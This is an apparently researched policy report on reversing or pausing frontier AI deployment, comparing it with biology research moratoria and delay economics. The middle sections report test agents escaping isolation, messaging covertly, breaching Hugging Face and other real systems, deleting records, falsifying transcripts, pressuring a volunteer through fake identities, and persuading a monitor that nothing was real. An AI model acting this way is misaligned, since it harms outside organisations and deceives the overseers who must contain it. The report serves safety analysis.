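Training in an isolated computing cluster is the easiest kind of experiment to reverse. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can discard later training and restore an earlier version, which is called rollback. Anthropic used rollback in February to remove three days of training from Mythos. Rollback restores the earlier model exactly if someone notices the fault. But if the discarded version has already generated training data for other models, its flaws may survive in them.

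Developers also have to know where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and locked away their weights. Six days later, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had since found, according to its technical report on the incident. It also had to stop work on models derived from the main one.

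Internal deployment is harder to reverse because the model's work remains after staff lose access to the model. By then, they have put its code into other systems and based decisions on its experiments. A developer can prepare by recording the model's changes, but if AI writes most of the company's code, removing those changes could mean rebuilding much of its software.

### Release through a company's servers

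A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version for every customer. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began the rollback three days after the release and finished in about a day. This restored the earlier behaviour, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Before the release, automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

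With staged access, a developer starts with a few users and admits more if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months in 2019, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The release is poor evidence of whether staging works, since GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm at any size. Staging can fail if outsiders get in early. The unauthorised access to Mythos in April came through a chain of breaches of third-party tools, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

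Regulatory sandboxes apply a similar idea to whole products. They are legal arrangements, unlike the computing sandboxes that contain a model during tests. A company tries its product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with limits on scale and time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining. The sandbox therefore seems to help firms attract investors, but the finding is not evidence that it catches dangerous products.

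The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI and lets authorities suspend a trial. It also lets developers test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, but only if people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This rule is sensible for software that ranks job applicants, but it would be much harder to satisfy for an agent that can send messages and change files across the internet.

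### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies or even find them all, and no authority can reach everyone who has one. Limiting the release to trusted people may not prevent this. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Users can also remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

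Nobody can withdraw an open model, which is sometimes useful. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of the usual days.

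Publishing weights can therefore be the right decision, but developers have to test for danger first. Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy was still less capable in both areas than o3, a model OpenAI already offered through its servers. Training such a copy is a much better test than checking whether the ordinary version refuses harmful requests, although attackers may later find better training methods than OpenAI used.

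### Use that people come to depend on

A company may find it hard to withdraw a model even when it is technically able to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some of them emotionally attached to the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It did not withdraw the model from ChatGPT again until February 2026.

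Institutions can also lose the skills they would need to go back. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the decline. Still, the finding is a good reason for hospitals to keep some doctors working without AI during a pilot, and to practise switching back before everyone relies on the new system.

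### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack came from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and ran the test in an environment it called "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access and were not supposed to communicate with one another. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in supporting software, and they exchanged messages using only permissions they already had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

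OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

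Agents were back on the internet by early 8 July. About three days later, on 11 July, they first extracted internal information from Hugging Face's servers, which did lasting harm. OpenAI did not notice them until its next alert on 19 July, 11 days after they got back online, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff could have stopped the test but misjudged how serious the behaviour was, a problem that better technology alone would not have fixed. OpenAI has since promised to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt the work.

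OpenAI's July repair restored the server, but some of the research model's training had taken place while agents could use the unauthorised channels, and its agents soon found a new way to communicate. On 19 July, agents running another model used material that earlier agents had left in the system to regain administrator access. A proper rollback would have had to cover the model and everything the agents had stored, as well as the server.

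At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. But it can't undo the copying of its data, and outsiders may also have copies because the agents passed some private data through public sites.

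Investigators also had to consider whether they could trust the records. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. METR did not check OpenAI's report, and its three investigators had six days on site, so this disagreement is unresolved. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

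### Other agents that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a mistake gave the model internet access, although it had been told in its instructions that it had none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* an incident that happened the same month, after it had deliberately allowed internet access.

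| Model | Intended limit | What it reached | When testers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet | Other organisations' systems | August, about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet | A company's database, where it copied data and deleted records | Late July, up to three months later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No internet | 15 systems that ran its harmful software, and a security company's database | Late July, up to three months later |
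| Anthropic research model | No internet | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Late July, up to three months later |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Internet open, but only for the assigned task | Real people and an open-source project | 28 July, up to three days later |

Anthropic's search shows how hard it can be to find the effects. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That review missed a set of transcripts, and the Opus 4.6 case turned up only when staff assembled records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe.

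In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three. The criticism seems fair, since the search began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. Owners can't replace a stolen password until they know about the theft, so late detection delays the repair.

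AISI noticed sooner and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

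The harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour before the public registry's security system removed it, and 15 systems ran it in that time. OpenAI's new procedure can take up to an hour to stop an agent, which would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face but too slow here. Some actions leave no time for a person to decide whether to stop them, so software has to block them first.

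### A safe test may miss the danger

These tests were dangerous partly because the testers wanted them to be informative. They switched off safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A milder test might have found very little. OpenAI later repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software its coding customers get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

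Difficult tasks also brought out the behaviour. OpenAI's hacking test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work for longer. A short test with easy tasks would have been safer, but it would have given false reassurance.

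**Simulated targets** remove most of the risk to outsiders. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't show how the newer models would act against a real company.

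Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the real incident, when it was false. Anthropic later replayed parts of that incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. This makes simulations hard to interpret, because a model that recognises one may behave differently elsewhere. A model that can't tell a simulation from a real system is a good test subject, but it is very dangerous if the isolation fails.

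**Smaller or weaker models** are likely to do less damage when something goes wrong, but their good behaviour can mislead researchers about stronger models. AISI judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Weaker models are more useful when researchers deliberately train them to misbehave and check whether monitors detect it.

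**Stronger isolation** means that a single flaw should no longer be enough for a model to escape. OpenAI now requires two independent network barriers around high-risk work. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model try to escape before the real test, ideally inside a second sandbox and always without internet access. This escape attempt is itself a fairly reversible experiment, and it tests the containment before anyone relies on it. Even so, OpenAI's repaired systems let an agent reach the internet again in September. A completely sealed test also can't show how an agent treats real people online.

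**Monitoring** has to work while the agent is acting. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its incidents, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Monitors should therefore judge an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies were testing against incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching a new kind.

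An alert is useful only if the shutdown works. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given type, and to end a test automatically if staff don't answer an alert. The break-in at Hugging Face happened over a weekend, so a good drill would be to stage a harmless fake escape on a Sunday night and time how long it takes to stop every copy. If stopping them takes longer than an agent would plausibly need to do lasting harm, the real test should not run near systems that other people use.

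## Three research pauses in biology

Biologists faced the problem of experiments that might escape long before AI developers did. In 1974 and 2024, scientists asked one another to stop work because they doubted anyone could contain the results. In between, the US government stopped some virus research by withholding funding.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA at chosen points and joining pieces from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974 other researchers had given bacteria DNA from toads and fruit flies, as well as new combinations of antibiotic resistance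 genes.

Berg and ten colleagues described these advances in a letter to Science that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one kind used animal tumour viruses and the other made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant DNA work could continue, though they advised caution with animal genes.

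The signatories had no authority over other laboratories. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected the laboratories. Few laboratories could do the work, their staff knew one another, and academics gain little from results they can't publish. These conditions make compliance among academics believable, but they wouldn't have exposed a secret programme such as Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union was setting up at the time to apply modern genetics to weapons.

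About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most work could resume if researchers built containment into the design of each experiment and matched it to the estimated risk, on a scale from minimal to high. A few experiments, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens, were to wait for better containment.

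The conference also recommended biological containment, which meant using bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory in case someone carried them out. Roy Curtiss's laboratory at the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli*, called χ1776, that needed nutrients supplied by the experimenter and died on contact with bile salts in the gut. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required some experiments to use a host strain so weak that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could perpetuate the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Researchers who used a weakened host could often work in a less elaborate laboratory.

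Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the guidelines still cover all relevant research at such an institution, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH relaxed them from the late 1970s, when the experiments began to look less dangerous than people had feared.

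No epidemic is known to have come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the pause prevented one, since the hazards were probably small to begin with. A better argument for the pause is that in under two years it produced a new safeguard and rules that laboratories followed. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* says the conference's wider significance remains controversial. Critics often say that the scientists wrote rules for themselves and kept weapons and broader ethical questions off the agenda.

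### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus might evolve this ability naturally, but an escaped copy could have started a pandemic. Leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year from January 2012.

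The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. The lapses led officials to reconsider whether gain-of-function experiments were worth the risk, although the lapses hadn't involved such experiments. The government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It also stopped work under existing contracts. It only asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily, according to a list of questions and answers from the U.S. Government (2014).

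Researchers could still monitor natural flu viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models. An agency head could also exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

NIH initially identified 18 projects and sent letters to 14 institutions. Discover reports that 21 studies lost funding, and NIH eventually exempted roughly half of them. In December 2014, for example, it let Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland continue his MERS experiments. Some of the paused research might protect people. Researchers had been adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill so that they could test drugs and vaccines, Clinical Leader (2014) reported.

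Compliance depended largely on what researchers told their funder. In May 2016, 19 months into the pause, NIAID (2016), the NIH institute for infectious diseases, wrote to the research group EcoHealth Alliance. A progress report on its work with bat coronaviruses suggested that the pause might apply. NIAID later decided that it didn't, but told the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice became sicker with one altered virus, which EcoHealth disputed. (NIH also said that the viruses in question were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.)

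People still disagree about whether the pause should have covered some of this work. In one experiment in Wuhan, researchers put the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, one side argues that this wasn't an enhancement because the original virus could infect human cells too.

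The government planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, when a new review system was ready (NIH, 2017). Under that system, a panel would review risky proposals one at a time and ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Officials still hadn't decided what to do about a handful of the paused studies, according to a summary in the University of Wisconsin's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

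The pause stopped some experiments and led to a permanent review, but it is much harder to establish whether it made anyone safer. The risk study done for the government could compare experiments with one another but couldn't estimate the absolute danger, because data on laboratory accidents were poor. The health department also kept the panel's assessments private, so outsiders couldn't judge how strict the panel was.

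### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. The order covered far more than three viruses, because its definition included making any harmful organism resistant to treatment if doing so could seriously harm society.

The following month, NIH explained to researchers how it would end or suspend such work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). NIAID staff listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's leadership overruled them and paused the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and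 flagged 172 more. The order may have affected so much tuberculosis research because drug resistance is a central problem in treating the disease. The microbiologists' society ASM (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous research and sends borderline proposals to an independent panel. Researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years if an answer is false. Anyone who unexpectedly finds that their work has become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours.

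The policy doesn't fully cover privately funded research. Institutions with federal funding must report risky work even when others pay for it, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar controls. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned date for implementing the policy. The original suspension was to continue until agencies had issued guidance and set up the reviews, so it would last at least about 18 months.

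Virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy because it makes researchers think about the risks before they apply for funding. ASM (2026) objects that the policy's broad definitions will obstruct work on infectious diseases. ASM has a point, since NIH's leaders and specialists had already disagreed about which projects to pause. So far, it is much easier to document the suspended grants than any reduction in risk.

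### Mirror life, from December 2024

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by binding to molecules of the usual shape, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium.

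Nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread without limit. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to say they wouldn't fund it. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US government grant for mirror cell research, according to *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column in Mint.

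As in 1974, the scientists had no power beyond their standing with colleagues and funders. They didn't ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research leading toward a mirror organism should be restricted.

Scientists have since held follow-up meetings in Manchester and Paris. The European Commission's ethics advisers have added mirror life to the emerging issues they track, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*. The strongest government measure so far is a footnote in the July 2026 US policy that counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. The footnote bars federal funding for creating them but does not restrict private research or most foreign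 research. RAND's *Mirror Life* links to a proposed US strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Its rationale is that containment would be impossible once the knowledge spread.

The halt has no end date or inspectors. Mint says it has held, but nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in two years anyway, so the halt will not really be tested until a laboratory is close to building one.

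### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited gain-of-function research as a precedent, arguing that society had paused dangerous technologies before. Mint asks why AI researchers didn't manage to halt their work as the mirror-life scientists did, and names five conditions that kept the mirror-life halt in place. The table also applies these conditions to the other cases.

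| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm would be uncontainable | No, only that it might be serious | No | Largely | No |
| No commercial money behind the dangerous work | Very little yet | Little | None | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| A community small enough to coordinate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few leading companies, but in rival countries |
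| No state trying to get there first | Not openly | Not openly | Yes | No |
| Pioneers willing to stop their own work | Yes, temporarily | For a year from 2012 | Yes | Some individuals, and companies for weeks |

Mint suggests that the halt might have failed if any one of the five conditions had been missing, but the older cases make that doubtful. The recombinant DNA moratorium held although scientists disagreed about the danger, and the 2014 pause stopped researchers who wanted to continue, because the government paid for their work. One strong source of pressure can apparently make up for missing conditions. Private investors supply most of the capital for AI, so a government would need a law to get the same power.

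The timing of the moratorium also mattered, because it would probably have been much harder to agree on once companies had products to protect, as AI companies do now. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of recombinant DNA and a signatory of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines.

AI developers have already borrowed the idea of matching containment to risk. Anthropic loosely based the safety levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy on laboratories' four biosafety levels. But the weakened bacteria have no good counterpart in AI. Researchers could test χ1776 by counting survivors, but an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

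Verifying a pause may be easier in AI than in biology, at least for large training runs, because they need data centres that inspectors could find, whereas a small laboratory can do dangerous biology unnoticed. But officials couldn't agree on what "enhanced" meant for a virus, and they would have at least as much difficulty separating safety research from capability research.

Mirror life is also unusual in that most of the benefits don't require the dangerous product. A company can sell a mirror-image drug without making a mirror cell. In frontier AI, however, the abilities that customers pay for, such as writing software and working for long periods without help, are largely the ones that make a model dangerous.

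## What delay costs and who may impose it

Slowing frontier AI delays its benefits along with its dangers. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large the benefits are, whose interests count, and how much the extra time improves safety. Another question is who has the right to impose the delay on everyone else.

### The case against delay

The strongest argument against delay is that people are dying now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it by a year would lead to many millions of preventable deaths. Clinical trials and manufacturing would slow the first cures, but a later start would still move the whole schedule back. A pause that exempted specialised medical models would lead to fewer deaths, because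 some of the cures might not need a frontier model.

Delay also postpones growth. If advanced AI raised the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year, starting a year later would leave people about 7% poorer at each later date for as long as the fast growth lasted. Customers would also lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under Gan's main policy.

Delay would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that stronger AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and wars. A pause might also shift power to less careful developers. PauseAI concedes that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a pause could give less safety-minded companies time to catch up, but replies that those companies would have to stop too, until developers could prove that AI was safe. This reply holds only where someone can enforce the pause. Bostrom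 warns that work might move underground or to uncooperative states. If the rules exempted national security, it might move into military programmes, with less outside scrutiny and more emphasis on destructive uses.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

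He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If superintelligence went well, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once, with a probability $x$ that everyone dies, therefore raises life expectancy if

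$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, it would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a pause is temporary.

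### When some delay is still best

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), $m_1$ is the rate afterwards, and $r$ is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, and the chance of dying before an otherwise successful launch is also about 2%.

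The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without any discounting of future years.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
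| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research finishes the job early, so the longest delays come in between.

Gan assumes a level of productivity that, with the usual amount of safety research, would remove about 65% of the danger each year. At that rate, Bostrom's formula gives a recommended wait of about nine months if the initial risk is 5%, and more than three years if it is 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure. Combining the two models is rough because they describe the danger differently, but it suggests that someone who cares only about people alive today could still support a long pause if they thought the risk was high enough.

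### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

The pace of safety research probably varies. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects it to slow down later as they run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the following year, before the rate returns to 5%. Pausing for 1.3 years once AGI exists would cut the remaining risk by nearly half, while the same extra time before AGI would cut it by about 6.5%. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

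In Bostrom's model, when people can also speed up the work before AGI, doing so is often the best policy because the productive period starts sooner. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would let the launch date depend on safety tests rather than fix it in advance. In his model, the tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing, mainly because the most capable model in Gan's scenario is very dangerous to keep running during a pause. Bostrom's main scenarios assume that a finished system adds no danger until its developer deploys it widely. He also tests a doubling of the death rate once AGI exists, which shortens the best pauses only modestly. But a system that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could be far more dangerous. A late pause is therefore a good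 plan only if the developer can contain the system it is studying, which is a strong reason to start the pause earlier than Bostrom's tables suggest.

### Objections to counting only life-years

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the paper supports no particular policy. He also says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but he thinks it may be part of a reasonable view and is therefore worth working out.

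In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit and others objected that living people care about more than their own years of life. They also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. This addresses concern for family but not the wish for humanity to continue. Another commenter noted that the paper's model leaves out the possibility that almost successful alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death.

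The best launch date may differ from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so in Bostrom's model they should generally prefer an earlier launch. He thinks a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would allow less delay. Better treatments for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would reduce what everyone loses by waiting, as Bostrom agrees. A funder who wants a long pause therefore has a good reason to fund such treatments.

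### Jones's model of growth and risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by $g$ a year and carries a yearly probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

$$\delta\, v(c) \le g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and $v(c)$ rises. How fast it rises depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

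With growth of 10%, a yearly extinction risk of 1%, $\gamma = 2$ and consumption today set to 1, the value of life is $v(c) = 7c - 1$. Society should stop when $v(c)$ reaches $10/1 = 10$, which happens when consumption reaches $11/7 \approx 1.57$. That takes 4.5 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 4%. With $\gamma = 1$, the value of life rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start in either case, because $v(1) = 6$ and $2\% \times 6 = 12\%$ is more than the 10% gain. Jones made up the two risk levels, so the example mainly shows how strongly the answer depends on them.

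In a second model, society takes a one-time risk when it adopts AI, and AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI provides | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more of it. Longer lives justify a much larger one, so the argument against delay depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

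Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and on that view the acceptable risks would be lower.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that, in most scenarios, concern for existing people alone justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk.

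### Future generations

Giving weight to people who might live later usually makes delay look much less harmful. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would use up one hundred-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom himself made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

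Jones finds an exception when AI extends life. In the case of unlimited consumption with $\gamma = 2$, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI extends life, but lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if it doesn't. Longer lives would benefit every later generation and, with a constant birth rate, would also make the population larger. However, Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives after a temporary pause, so the 91% figure is not a reason to reject a pause.

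A permanent ban could be almost as bad for future generations as some catastrophes. So could a pause that led to a world war or a lasting dictatorship. Concern for the future is a reason for patience only if people can end the pause and it doesn't create comparable dangers.

### The precautionary principle and proportionality

The precautionary principle is the usual justification for acting before anyone has proved a danger. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions, such as the Wingspread Statement of 1998, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

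The standard objection to pausing is that delay also carries risk. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Applied to AI, it would forbid training a model that might escape, but also a pause that might delay a cancer cure or let a hostile state take the lead.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution should pass the same test used to justify it. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to stop AI, it is also enough to rule out a pause that might cause one. Steel adds that people should choose the least costly precaution that passes. This favours a short pause on the largest training runs over an indefinite ban on AI research, because the ban could cause a catastrophe in more ways and would cost more.

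The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle says that measures should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, take account of the costs of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as evidence improves. European courts also ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, a test that a halt could fail if researchers kept using the dangerous model internally. They also ask whether a milder measure would be enough, so a ban on all large models could fail if restricting a few risky uses gave the same protection.

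### How much evidence a pause needs

Waiting for proof that an AI system is dangerous can be irreversible if the proof is the disaster itself. Deaths caused by delaying AI are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to delay.

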